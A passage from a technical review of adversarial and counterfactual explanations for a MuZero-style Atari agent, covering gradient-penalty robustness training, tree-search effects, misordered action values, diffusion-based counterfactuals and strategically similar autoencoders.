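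To keep the second derivatives balanced, Woods and colleagues apply scale factors within the calculation and then undo them. In the two-weight network, one could multiply by fixed factors of 0.001 after the first layer and 1,000 after the second. These cancel, so the network can compute the same function with both weights set to 1. The response then changes at a rate of 1 with either weight, and the penalty affects both equally.

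Even so, single updates sometimes became extremely large. Adam, the optimiser, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If those gradients have been close to zero for a while, the divisor is tiny, and a sudden gradient from the penalty can produce an oversized step. Woods and colleagues cap Adam's step at 100. The cap only keeps training from breaking down and does not directly affect what an explanation looks like.

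### How strong the penalty should be, and what shape

The penalty must be strong enough to keep the agent from being fragile but weak enough to let it learn the game. For most of their later classifiers, Woods and colleagues set a target for the training loss and had the program adjust the penalty's strength after every batch. The penalty rose when the loss was below the target, since the network then had spare capacity, and fell when the loss was above it. On CIFAR-10, this gave 81.0% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for a fixed penalty, with almost the same robustness.

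A target loss is harder to choose for an agent than for a classifier. A classifier's labels stay the same during training, so a given loss always means roughly the same thing. An agent learns from its own games and tree search. As it improves, it reaches new parts of the game, the rewards grow and the search becomes more decisive, so the loss can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the penalty. The 2024 method instead sets a target for the size of the gradient of the chosen action's log probability. This gradient measures how much the agent's preference for its action changes when the screen changes slightly, which is much closer to what the penalty is meant to control.

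The new target has a weakness of its own, because the log probability also depends on how confident the agent is. With two actions, its gradient equals

(1 − p) × the gradient of the score gap

where p is the probability of the chosen action and the score gap is the difference between the two actions' scores before the softmax. If the gap's gradient has size 10, the log probability's gradient is 4 when the agent is 60% sure and only 0.3 when it is 97% sure. An agent could therefore approach the target by becoming more confident, without becoming any less sensitive to the screen, and the program would respond by weakening the penalty. Many frames in a game like Beamrider have one clearly best move, so this could happen often.

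The last correction lowers the exponent applied to each response in the penalty, from 2 in the classifier version to 1.25 in the 2024 version. The lower exponent favours sparse gradients, meaning that an output responds to a few inputs and ignores the rest. For example, a change of fixed Euclidean size can move an output that responds to one pixel at a rate of 1 as far as an output that responds to 100 pixels at a rate of 0.1 each, but the new penalty favours the first.

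| Exponent | One pixel at 1 | 100 pixels at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

Squaring penalizes the two outputs equally, but an exponent of 1.25 penalizes the spread-out response 5.6 times as much. The lower exponent also keeps pushing faint responses toward zero. With squaring, the penalty's gradient at a response of 0.0001 is one ten-thousandth of its gradient at a response of 1, so training soon stops shrinking the fainter response. An exponent of 1.25 raises that fraction to a tenth.

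Sparse gradients should make the result easier to read, since they concentrate changes in a few places, but they may reduce robustness. When Woods and colleagues compared exponents on CIFAR-10 in 2019, an exponent of 1 gave an accuracy-robustness area of 0.0069 and an exponent of 2 gave 0.0124, at the same accuracy of about 81%. Higher exponents gave slightly more robustness and less accuracy. They did not test 1.25, the exponent chosen in 2024, and an agent may behave differently from a classifier. Still, 1.25 is closer to the less robust exponent of 1, so it probably gives up some robustness for cleaner pictures.

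### From a trained agent to an altered frame

Once training ends, the agent's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Woods and colleagues describe the main parts of the method, a target action, the gradient and a pull towards the original image, but leave several settings open. Anyone rebuilding the method would have to choose these settings, and the 2019 classifiers are the natural source of starting values.

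1. Take the input on which the agent acted, and record its policy and Q-values. This is the baseline for comparison.
2. Choose a target action, such as "left". The paper states this step. It leaves open how to pick the target when there are many alternatives.
3. Compute the gradient of the agent's preference for the target action with respect to the input, and move the picture a small step in the direction that strengthens the preference. The paper states that the program follows the gradient. It leaves the length and number of the steps open. The attacks on the 2019 classifiers took 450 steps and rescaled each gradient to a fixed length.
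4. Pull the picture back towards the original with an L1 term, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all input values. The paper states this step too, but leaves the weight of the pull open.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep every value within the range a real picture can have. The stopping rule is open. One could stop once the target action becomes the preferred one, or carry on until the picture no longer changes.
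6. Show the altered picture next to the original, together with the policy and Q-values before and after.

The choice of target in step 2 affects which question the explanation answers. Suppose the policy gives "right" 50%, "straight on" 40% and "left" 10%. The program could raise "left" to 30% by taking all 20 points from "straight on", and the agent would still go right. The picture would then show what makes going left more attractive than going straight, but the user had asked why the agent went right. The 2019 method also had a negative version, which lowered the probability of a chosen class instead of raising it. Applying that version to "right" would come closer to answering the user's question.

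Step 4 largely determines what the user sees. One can write steps 3 and 4 together as a search for the change δ that maximises

y(x + δ) − λ · Σⱼ |δⱼ|

where y is now the preference for the target action and λ is the weight of the pull. An input value is worth changing only if y responds to it at a rate above λ, so λ acts as a price.

The invented Beamrider formula from the previous section shows the effect of λ. The margin between "right" and "left" responds to the obstacle's nearness at a rate of 3, to the sector number at 0.5, and to each of 10,000 background pixels at 0.06. If λ is 1, only the obstacle moves. If λ is 0.1, the sector number also changes. If λ is 0.05, all 10,000 pixels change as well, and the picture fills with static. Because the formula is linear, each value that changes goes to the end of its range. In a real network, the response usually weakens as the change grows,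 so the change stops when the response falls to λ.

A feature that stays the same in the altered picture may still influence the agent, but too weakly to outweigh the penalty for changing it. With a stronger penalty, the published Beamrider explanation that altered the sector number might have left it unchanged, and nobody would have noticed that the number influenced the agent. A user who wants to know everything the agent reacts to would need to see pictures made with several values of λ.

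The L1 penalty doesn't replace the robustness training, because a background pixel with a rate of 4 would still be the first thing to change at any of the penalty weights above, and only training can lower that rate.

The gradient is also computed for the past frames in the agent's input, which show which way an obstacle is moving. If the program shifts the obstacle in an earlier frame, the agent may infer a different speed even though the latest frame stays the same. A user who sees only the latest frame would see no change in the explanation.

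### Two changes to the agent that reach the user

Woods and colleagues also changed the agent itself, and two of these changes affect what the user sees. The first is how the agent predicts rewards. Instead of one expected number, it predicts a distribution, modelled as a mixture of Gaussians:

p(r) = Σᵢ wᵢ · N(r; μᵢ, σᵢ²)

Each component is a bell curve with its own centre μᵢ and spread σᵢ, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose a shot has a 70% chance of hitting a ship worth 50 points and otherwise earns nothing. The average is 35 points, a score the shot never earns. A single bell curve with the right average and spread would peak at 35. A mixture can put one narrow peak at 50 and another at 0, so a user can see that the shot is a gamble.

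The distribution also helps readers interpret an altered picture. If the alteration lowers the average from 35 points to 25, the hit may have become less likely, down from 70% to 50%, or the target may have become less valuable, worth about 36 points instead of 50. The average alone doesn't show which of these reasons not to shoot applies, but the two peaks do if the display shows the whole distribution.

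The second change is a faster search. Standard tree search runs its simulations one after another because each depends on the visit counts from earlier ones. Woods and colleagues replaced it with particle swarm tree search. Particle swarm methods move a group of candidates at once and steer them by the best results found so far. The new search was about ten times faster and, in limited trials, "equally effective".

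The speed is useful for a decision tool because users don't like waiting and the tool may need to search again for every altered picture. The claim of equal effectiveness is weaker support for explanations than it seems, because an explanation concerns a particular frame, and two searches can earn the same score over a whole game but choose different moves in that frame.

### Explaining the network or explaining the search

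A MuZero-style agent ranks actions in at least two ways. The network immediately outputs a policy and a set of Q-values. Tree search then counts how many of its simulations began with each action. The penalty and the altered pictures both target the network's outputs, but the agent acts on the result of the search.

The search can lead the agent to choose a different move from the one its policy network rates highest. Suppose the network gives "left" a probability of 70% and "right" 30%. In the simulated futures, moving left usually ends in a collision, so the average returns, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are 0.2 for "left" and 0.8 for "right". If these averages hold steady, MuZero's selection formula assigns 41 of 50 simulations to "right" and 9 to "left", so the agent will most likely go right.

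Now a user asks what would have made the agent go left. The policy network already gives "left" a probability of 70%. The program may add something to the picture that raises this to 90%, and the user will take the addition to be the answer. But if the simulated futures still end in a collision, well over half of the simulations will still begin with "right". With the original policy, the visits would split evenly only if the gap between the average returns shrank from 0.6 to about 0.14. Such a change would have to make the collision less likely, for example by moving the obstacle away. An explanation built on the Q-value of "left" would have a better chance of finding it than one built on the policy, because the Q-value estimates the same returns.

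MuZero's final choice is also partly random. It samples an action with probability proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the action's visit count and T is a temperature. Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered T from 1 to 0.25 during Atari training. With 41 visits to right and 9 to left, the agent goes right 82% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.8% of the time at 0.25. If it happens to go left at the higher temperature, right still had more visits, and no feature of the screen explains why the agent did not take the more visited action. A decision tool can avoid this by always recommending the most visited action.

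The method follows the gradient of the network's outputs because they change smoothly with the screen. The visit counts have no useful gradient, since they are whole numbers and the search takes the action with the highest score at each branching point. A tiny change to the screen usually leaves every count the same and occasionally makes one jump, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the program no direction to follow.

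The training penalty also smooths some of the predictions used in the search, because the program samples outputs at random rollout times. This should make the search steadier, but it isn't guaranteed to, because small shifts in many predictions can still add up to a different choice when two actions are nearly tied.

How much the distinction matters depends on how often the search overrules the policy network. Training makes them agree more often, because the network learns to predict the search's visit counts. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) compared them by letting trained MuZero agents act from either the policy network or the search. Searching during play added little reward in most of the eight tasks, but it helped more in 9x9 Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. This is reassuring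 for Atari, but an average over whole games can hide the few frames in which the search prevents a disaster, and users are especially likely to want explanations for those frames.

The policy network also shapes the search, since actions with a high policy probability get tried first. In *Cart Pole*, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) compared searches with and without this guidance. The results suggest that the policy may also keep the search away from futures that the learned model predicts badly. So an altered picture that shifts only the policy can still affect the final action by redirecting the search. The new action may then rest on a poor prediction, in which case the change in the picture would be a misleading guide to what matters in the game.

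One way to test whether an explanation holds for the whole agent is to rerun the search on the altered picture and see which action it selects. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) found Go positions in which small changes misled agents even with tree search, although more simulations generally made this harder. An altered picture that changes the network's preference is therefore less likely to change the final action the longer the agent searches. Another option is to let the agent act on the policy network alone, so that the explanation covers everything that decides the move. This would probably weaken play only a little in many Atari games but much more in Go.

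Other researchers explain the search directly. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, call this field Explainable Search. They propose building explanations from the extra data that common refinements of tree search collect, which requires no knowledge of the particular game. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give a language model the recorded search. Their system classifies a user's question by type, checks whether the search tree contains enough evidence to answer it, and extends the tree where needed. The language model then writes an answer from the visit counts, value estimates and risk information.

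An answer of this kind might be that the agent rejected "left" because most simulations that began with it lost the ship within four steps. Unlike an altered picture, this describes the calculation that produced the move. But it doesn't show which part of the screen led the model to predict the loss. MuZero's search tree also consists of latent states, which a person cannot read.

The two kinds of explanation could be combined. The search record would show which prediction ruled out "left", such as a low value four steps ahead. The program could then alter the current frame until that prediction changed. The 2024 training method suits this well because its penalty already covers outputs several steps ahead, at least along the actions the agent took. The user would learn which prediction decided the move and what on the screen it depended on.

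## How robustness training changes the agent

An adversarial explanation describes an agent trained with a gradient penalty. When someone builds a decision tool from scratch, that is also the agent that gives the advice. But someone who wants to know why an existing agent turned right would have to retrain it with the penalty, and the retrained agent might turn right for different reasons. The penalty's other effects on the agent matter in both cases.

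In the one comparison Woods and colleagues report, their modified agent averaged 9,135 points per episode and a plain one 9,274, a difference of 1.5%. To shift the modified agent's policy as much as the plain agent's, an attack had to make a change with 1.81 times the RMSE. The penalty therefore seems to have made the agent harder to manipulate while barely lowering its score.

The agent was trained with a weaker penalty than the classifiers so that it would keep playing well. For the classifiers, weak penalties barely reduced accuracy, but only strong ones made the alterations legible. The agent's factor of 1.81, with hardly any loss of score, looks similar to the classifiers' results with weak penalties.

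Woods and colleagues do not give the two RMSE values behind the ratio, so it is also unclear whether a person could see the alterations. For example, if an RMSE of 0.003 were enough to change the plain agent's decision, the modified agent's would change at 0.0054, and both alterations would be practically invisible. They expect a significantly higher accuracy-robustness area but leave measuring it to future work. They compare one network of each kind and do not report how much the results vary between training runs. The 1.81 applies only to the policy, and they give no matching figure for the Q-values or for the move that tree search selects.

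Similar scores also don't show that the two agents value their options alike. A score depends on the actions an agent takes, but a user who asks "why not left?" wants to know about an action the agent rejected.

### What robust agents learn about rejected actions

*How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) argues that robustness training damages an agent's knowledge of the actions it does not take. The training methods it examines enforce local invariance, meaning the agent's best action must stay the same for every input within a distance ε of the real one.

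Korkmaz first proves that this requirement can conflict with correct Q-values. The proof uses an agent whose Q-values are weighted sums of its inputs, and two situations, A and B, that are a distance of 1 apart, with ε set to 0.05. In A, action 1 is worth 0.005 and action 2 is worth 0. In B, action 1 is worth 0.8 and action 2 is worth 1. Each Q-value changes linearly between A and B, so if the agent's Q-values are correct in both situations, its preferred action switches at a distance of about 0.024 from A. This is within ε, so the agent is not invariant.

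The agent can become invariant by valuing the two actions in A at 0.8 and 0.7. It still prefers the correct action, and the lines now cross a third of the way along, but it overestimates action 1 by a factor of 160. This example is extreme because invariance forces the agent to have a clear preference in A, where the actions' true values differ by only 0.005.

The second proof is about the order of the other actions. Action 1 is the best in A and the worst in B, action 2 is the reverse, and action 3 comes second in both. Ordinary Q-learning minimises the temporal-difference loss, which measures how far a Q-value is from the next reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. A standard robust method adds this penalty for every situation s:

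max over s′ within ε of s, and over a ≠ a*, of [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a*)]

Here a* is the agent's preferred action in s. The penalty falls when the preferred action gains value or its strongest rival loses value.

Suppose the best action is worth 1, the second-best 0.20 and the worst 0.17. If the weights for the best and worst actions rise by 10% and those for the second-best fall by 10%, the values in A become 1.10 for the best, 0.18 for the second-best and 0.187 for the worst, so the worst action now ranks second. With ε at 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the temporal-difference loss rises by about 0.007 while the penalty falls by about 0.20. The wrong values therefore have the lower total loss. This example proves that the robust loss can favour a wrong order, but not that training on a real game will produce one.

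Korkmaz tested this on three Atari games. The standard agent was a double deep Q-network, which learns Q-values and does not plan. The robust agents used three methods that change the network's loss. SA-MDP adds the penalty above, RADIAL penalises overlap between the ranges that two actions' Q-values can take under attack, and ORP minimises the largest temporal-difference error instead of the average.

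Each trained agent then had to take its second-ranked action in a random fraction of situations or, in other runs, its lowest-ranked action. The performance drop is the lost score as a share of the most the agent could have lost. The table gives the drop averaged over all fractions of situations from 0 to 1.

| Game | Forced action | Standard agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Second-ranked | 0.191 | 0.449 |
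| BankHeist | Lowest-ranked | 0.398 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | Second-ranked | 0.247 | 0.414 |
| RoadRunner | Lowest-ranked | 0.393 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | Second-ranked | 0.302 | 0.351 |
| Freeway | Lowest-ranked | 0.311 | 0.241 |

If an agent ranks its actions correctly, the lowest-ranked one should do the most damage. This held for the standard agent, although the difference in Freeway is within the margin of error. For the robust agent, the second-ranked action did more damage than the lowest-ranked one in all three games. This doesn't fit Korkmaz's description of the robust agents' values for rejected actions as random, because with random values the two actions would do about equal damage.

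The robust agents also had higher Q-values than the standard ones but earned similar scores, which fits the first proof. Korkmaz reports the same kind of differences for RADIAL in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*.

A Q-value estimates the return from one deviation followed by the agent's best play. The test doesn't quite match this, because half the weight in these averages falls on runs in which the agent deviated most of the time. A robust agent may cope badly with the unusual situations that result, which could explain why its second-ranked action lowers performance more than the standard agent's does. This explains less convincingly why that action lowers performance more than the robust agent's own lowest-ranked one, since the same agent has to recover in both cases.

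A user who has a reason not to follow the robust BankHeist agent's recommendation might ask for its second-best action. On average, that action would have been worse than the one the agent ranked last. An adversarial explanation would not reveal this problem, because it would correctly show what makes the agent favour the second-ranked action even though the ranking itself is wrong. The tool that Woods and colleagues propose also uses the gap in expected reward between the best and worst actions to estimate how much is at stake, and inflated or misordered Q-values would distort that estimate too.

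### Would a gradient penalty do the same?

The methods Korkmaz tested modify the temporal-difference loss, and the penalty in the second proof explicitly rewards a large lead for the preferred action. The gradient penalty in adversarial explanations makes every action's outputs less sensitive to the input without comparing the actions, so it does not directly encourage inflating the best action's output or lowering the runner-up's.

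It can still change the order in another way. Take the three-action example again, fit the agent directly to the true values, and add a squared gradient penalty to the squared error. The gradient of a weighted sum is just its weights, so one can solve this case exactly. The learned values in situation A are:

| Penalty strength | Best action | True runner-up | True worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.170 |
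| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.187 | 0.185 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.176 | 0.192 |

The agent now underestimates the best action instead of overestimating it. But at a strength of 0.2, it also values the worst action in A above the second-best. The penalty makes the values in neighbouring situations more alike, and the worst action in A is the best one in B, so its high value in B raises its value in A.

Steering in Beamrider may well have this structure. Moving left is the worst action when an obstacle is on the left and the best when it is on the right, while going straight could rank second in both cases. A heavily smoothed agent might then rank moving left above going straight even when the obstacle is on the left.

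The overestimation that Korkmaz found probably doesn't carry over to adversarial explanations, but the misordering might if the penalty is strong. Woods and colleagues used a weak penalty, which makes misordering less likely but also gives reason to doubt that their alterations are as legible as the best ones for classifiers. Strengthening the penalty to make the alterations clearer would increase the risk of misordering.

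A MuZero-style agent also differs from Korkmaz's agents because its tree search tries out actions that it then rejects. This may help the agent value those actions correctly, although the search relies on predictions that the penalty has also smoothed. Running Korkmaz's test on the plain and the modified agent, ideally with one forced action per episode and normal play afterwards, would do much to settle the question. Woods and colleagues report no such test, and their episode scores cannot replace it, because Korkmaz's robust agents also scored about as well as the standard ones.

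### When robustness costs reward

The scores sometimes fall. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained agents to control four simulated robots. They trained one version in the ordinary way and another against the strongest adversary, which shifts the agent's observations, within a limit, in whatever way reduces the reward most. In the table, the first number is the return without an attack, and the second is the lowest average return under six kinds of attack. BARPO is the remedy that Li and colleagues propose.

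| Task | Ordinary training | Strongest adversary | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary made the agents far more robust, but it reduced their return without an attack by between 32% and 72%. In principle, this loss is avoidable. If an adversary can only make shifts that leave the best action unchanged, the policy with the highest return without attacks can also have the highest return under them. Li and colleagues conclude that training fails to find this policy.

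The proposed explanation is that training improves a policy in small steps, each of which has to raise the expected return. The strongest adversary greatly lowers the return of fragile policies but barely affects robust ones. This creates valleys of low return between the robust policies, so training can get stuck at a robust policy that earns little. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, this happened from about a third of the starting policies.

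BARPO replaces the strongest adversary with a milder one, which searches for the shift that most changes the agent's action probabilities, whether or not that shift reduces reward by much. BARPO also mixes in some of the ordinary training objective. Even without that addition, agents trained against the milder adversary had returns 75% to 156% higher when not under attack than agents trained against the strongest one.

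The comparison with the strongest adversary overstates the need for BARPO. SA-PPO, an older method that adds a robustness penalty to ordinary training, scored between 3,518 and 5,367 on these tasks without attacks. BARPO's advantage over SA-PPO is clearer under attack, especially in Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but the tests covered only six attacks, and another could do more damage.

These results make the small loss of score in Beamrider more believable, since a gradient penalty involves no adversary and need not create the same valleys. But runs vary so much that Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported the median. Woods and colleagues compared a single pair of agents, whose scores could easily differ by more than 1.5% by chance.

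BARPO might also be a good way to prepare agents for adversarial explanations. Its adversary targets how far a small change to the input can shift the policy, which is the quantity behind the 1.81 figure. However, Li and colleagues did not produce explanations or test how the agents rank rejected actions. Their claim that robustness and reward are compatible does not contradict Korkmaz, because an agent can choose the best action in every state and still be wrong about the other actions.

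### Leaving the network unchanged

The alternative is to keep the original network and use an image generator to make the changes look real. Most recent methods use a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. These methods add some noise to the original picture, then remove it while using the classifier's gradient to steer the result towards another class.

*Back to the Feature* (2025) explains that the gradients of a classifier without robustness training tend to produce adversarial noise when used to alter a picture, even with a diffusion model. One method, DVCE, avoids this by adjusting the gradient towards that of a second, robust classifier, but the altered picture then depends on the second classifier as well as on the one the user asked about.

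Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) use no helper in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*. Their program uses a heat map to find the region that matters most for the original class, then has the diffusion model redraw only that region. On three pairs of ImageNet classes, the redrawn pictures changed a standard classifier's answer in 98.5% to 100% of cases. To turn a cougar cub into a cheetah, the program added black stripes and spots to its face and did not change the grass. Each picture took about 150 seconds to make.

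*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, much faster method that keeps the noise at one level, changes only regions where the classifier is sensitive, and stops once the requested class reaches a probability of 85%. It generated 1,000 small pictures of faces in 6.4 minutes. It changed the classifier's answer in at least 99.9% of cases on all five tasks, which included adding or removing a smile and removing a pacemaker from chest X-rays.

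A program can therefore now produce a realistic picture that changes a network's answer even if the network has had no robustness training, at least when the network is a classifier. But the picture may not show what the network relies on. Luu and colleagues themselves warn that generated details can mislead people into thinking that the classifier uses them. A generator trained on photographs will add whatever usually goes with the requested class, and the network may respond to only part of it.

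Tests by Zeng and colleagues show that a high success rate reveals little about which changes the classifier needed. A version of their method without the restriction to sensitive regions still changed the classifier's answer for 95.2% of the smile pictures, but it altered an average of 2.95 unrelated attributes per face, compared with 1.22 for the full method. A viewer of any one picture cannot tell the needed changes from the others.

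Luu and colleagues checked several of their pictures with heat maps, which highlighted the new details. This is weak support, because they had used the same heat-map technique to choose which region to redraw. A better test would be to undo the changes one at a time and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

A generator can also hide what the network uses. The invented Beamrider agent described earlier turned left when 10,000 background pixels darkened by 0.002. A diffusion model would probably remove such a change as noise and move the obstacle instead. The agent would turn left in the new picture, but the user would never learn that an invisible change was enough. The agent would also still have this weakness, which robustness training tries to remove.

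*Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises the same general concern about counterfactuals that do not match a model's decision logic, and cites work that puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) recommends showing several different counterfactuals for each decision. In its example, a classifier stops labeling a person blond if their hair gets darker or if they grow a beard. A single natural-looking picture might show only the darker hair and miss the beard's dubious role.

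Another approach is to build the classifier into the generator. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) does this with a layer of human-readable concepts that guides the changes, so it doesn't need a separate classifier that can handle noisy images. But this gives up the main advantage of using a generator, because the explanation now describes a specially built classifier rather than an existing one.

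All of these results are for classifiers. For MuZero, a generator would have to move the obstacle consistently through all 32 input frames. *Back to the Feature* makes some progress towards this by generating counterfactuals for video classifiers. A generator for MuZero would also need training on recorded games, which would include few examples of rare situations, and these are often the ones users want explained. An older kind of generator produced the Ms. Pacman frame in which Ms. Pacman is missing.

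## Reconstructing inputs the agent treats as the same

A user may also want to know which changes to the screen would make no difference to the agent. To show this, Woods and colleagues built the strategically similar autoencoder (SSA), which generates different screens that the agent maps to the same latent state. If an object appears in every generated screen, they take this as a sign that it is important to the agent.

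### Reversing the autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it (input → latent → input). Training penalises the difference between the input and its reconstruction, so the code keeps whatever accounts for most of the visible variation. An SSA starts with the agent's latent state, generates a screen from it and encodes that screen (latent → input → latent). Training penalises the difference between the two latent states, so the generated screen need not look like the original.

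In an invented game, the screen is 96 by 96 greyscale pixels. A white obstacle of 10 by 10 pixels is on the left or the right, and the background's brightness is 0.1 or 0.5. All four combinations are equally common. Brightness never affects reward, and the agent's latent state records only the obstacle's side, so the dark and bright screens with the obstacle on the left share a latent state.

Suppose an ordinary autoencoder has a code that can hold either which side the obstacle is on or the brightness, but not both. If the code holds the side, the decoder outputs a brightness of 0.3, which is off by 0.2 on 9,116 pixels, for a squared error of about 365. If the code holds the brightness, the decoder is wrong only in the two patches where the obstacle might be, and the squared error averages 26.5. The autoencoder will therefore encode the brightness and draw a grey patch on both sides.

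The SSA does the opposite. Given the latent state for "left", it can draw a dark or a bright screen, but it has to put the obstacle on the left, because otherwise the screen would encode to a different latent state. A user who sees both drawings learns that the agent ignores the brightness.

An exact match of latent states would give the user even more information, because the policy, the Q-values and the tree search all start from the latent state. All three would be the same for both screens, including the search, which adversarial explanations leave out.

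### How the generator learns

The latent state in the example contains nothing about the background, so the generator needs another input that determines what to draw there. Put together from the components that Woods and colleagues describe, training goes roughly like this:

1. Run a frame from a recorded game through the trained agent to get its latent state z.
2. Draw a vector v of random numbers, the variance vector, to stand for everything visible that z leaves out.
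3. Have the generator G draw a screen, G(z, v).
4. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell drawn screens from real ones, and train the generator to fool it.
5. Read z and v back from the drawn screen, and penalise errors in either.
6. Draw another screen with the same z and a different v, and reward the generator for making the two screens differ.

The idea of reading v back comes from *VEEGAN* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2017), which uses it to counter mode collapse, where a generator produces only a few of the kinds of picture in its training data. In the invented game, a generator that draws only dark screens might still fool the discriminator, since many real screens are dark. Suppose v is −1 or 1 with equal probability. If every screen is dark whatever the value of v, the best guess for the network that reads v back, called the reconstructor, is 0, which gives a squared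 error of 1. If −1 produces dark screens and 1 produces bright ones, the error can fall to 0, so training the generator to reduce this error encourages it to use v.

Real frames come without a v, so the reconstructor estimates one. Training pushes these estimates to look the same for real and drawn frames, so they don't help the discriminator. Woods and colleagues found that the network still tended to rely on z and make little use of v. When the reconstructor cannot predict a number in v, ordinary squared error pulls its estimate to the average, which is zero. Woods and colleagues changed the loss so that the meaning of such a number can shift until it represents something the reconstructor can predict.

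The reward for differences comes from *StarGAN v2* (Choi, Uh and colleagues, 2019), a system that redraws faces and animals in other styles. It adds up the absolute differences between the pixels of two drawings:

‖G(z, v₁) − G(z, v₂)‖₁

Training increases this sum. In tests on celebrity faces, adding the term raised a standard measure of diversity from 0.405 to 0.452, and the pictures also became more realistic by another measure.

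For an SSA, the term has the side effect of favoring changes to large areas over changes to small objects. In the invented game, the dark and bright screens differ by 9,116 × 0.4, or about 3,646. Moving a second white object, which the agent ignores, to another place on a dark screen would add only 180. Changing the background therefore adds about 20 times as much, so the generator may leave small objects where they are even if the agent ignores them.

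The agent's weights stay fixed while the generator, discriminator and reconstructor learn, so one can build an SSA for an agent already in use. Guei and colleagues, by contrast, trained their decoder together with MuZero, so the decoder's loss also shaped the latent states. In Breakout, the decoded images became much clearer when that loss had a high weight and when training also aligned predicted latent states with encoded ones. The images therefore come from agents trained partly to produce latent states that can be decoded.

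Woods and colleagues' brief description of their method doesn't make clear whether the agent itself or a separate network reads z back from a drawn screen. A separate network could recover z from a screen that the agent would encode differently. Running the finished drawings through the agent would show whether it encodes them as z, but Woods and colleagues don't report how closely the latent states match.

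### What a preserved feature shows

Differences between reconstructions are better evidence than similarities. If two screens have different backgrounds but the agent gives them the same latent state, that one pair proves the agent ignores the difference. A feature may stay the same in every reconstruction because the decision depends on it, but there could be other reasons.

Even a difference between the drawing and the original input proves little if their latent states match only loosely. For example, if five of the 9,216 numbers in MuZero's latent state record the sector number, a drawing with the wrong sector could match the other 9,211 perfectly and have a tiny average error, although the policy might depend on those five. The policy and the Q-values are therefore worth comparing as well.

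A preserved feature may also be in the latent state without affecting the choice of action. For example, the number of lives left could change how many points the agent expects without changing which way it should steer. The SSA would preserve the number of lives, and a user might wrongly think it was a reason the agent steered right.

Research on language networks shows how much unused information a network can carry. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that tries to identify a property from a network's internal numbers. For these networks, the probe identified the tense of new sentences 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 80% to 83% for networks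 trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word representations. When the networks started from random representations instead, probes identified tense in only 60% to 63% of cases. Something similar probably happens in game-playing agents. A network that processes images passes on much of what it receives, and training does little to remove details that do no harm.

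*Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly notes that later layers may be unable to use information that a probe can read. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports such a case in planning. A planner using a learned model of a two-room environment reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Closing the gap did not require changing the model, because it already encoded the information that the planner could not use.

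*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a network uses a property by removing that property from the internal representation and measuring the effect on the task. For MuZero, one could remove the number of lives from the latent state and see whether the policy changes.

The generator can also preserve a feature because it has copied a correlation. Suppose the background is bright in every recorded game where the obstacle is on the left. The discriminator would then reject a dark screen with the obstacle on the left, so the SSA would draw only bright screens in that case. The user would see brightness preserved in every drawing, although the agent ignores it. Simply leaving out the discriminator is not an option, because it keeps the drawings realistic.

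Finally, the published case studies compare three drawings, which may be too few. If a feature differs in 20% of the drawings a generator could make, all three will preserve it 51% of the time (0.8³). Reducing this to below 5% requires 14 drawings.

One can distinguish most of these cases by editing the feature in the original screen and running the result through the agent:

| Why every drawing preserves the feature | Latent state after the edit | Decision after the edit |
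|---|---|---|
| The decision depends on it | Changes | Changes |
| The latent state holds it, but the decision doesn't depend on it | Changes | Stays the same |
| The generator copied a correlation | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| There were too few drawings | Stays the same | Stays the same |

More reconstructions will separate the last two cases, because a feature preserved by chance will eventually vary. The edit has to look plausible, since an agent may react to a clumsy edit only because it is unfamiliar.

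In one published Beamrider frame, an obstacle and two enemy ships appear in both drawings. The obstacle probably matters to the decision, because adversarial explanations that moved or removed it also changed the agent's action. The ships are harder to judge because they are worth points, so the latent state would have to represent them even if they didn't influence the steering. They are also small, so the generator gains little from moving them.

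### What MuZero's latent states contain

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The car's position and velocity fully describe its situation. Although MuZero learned only from rewards and had a latent state of only four numbers, its latent states largely reproduced the map of positions and velocities, with some parts stretched and others compressed. Situations that are close on that map ended up far apart in the latent space if it takes many moves to get from one to the other.

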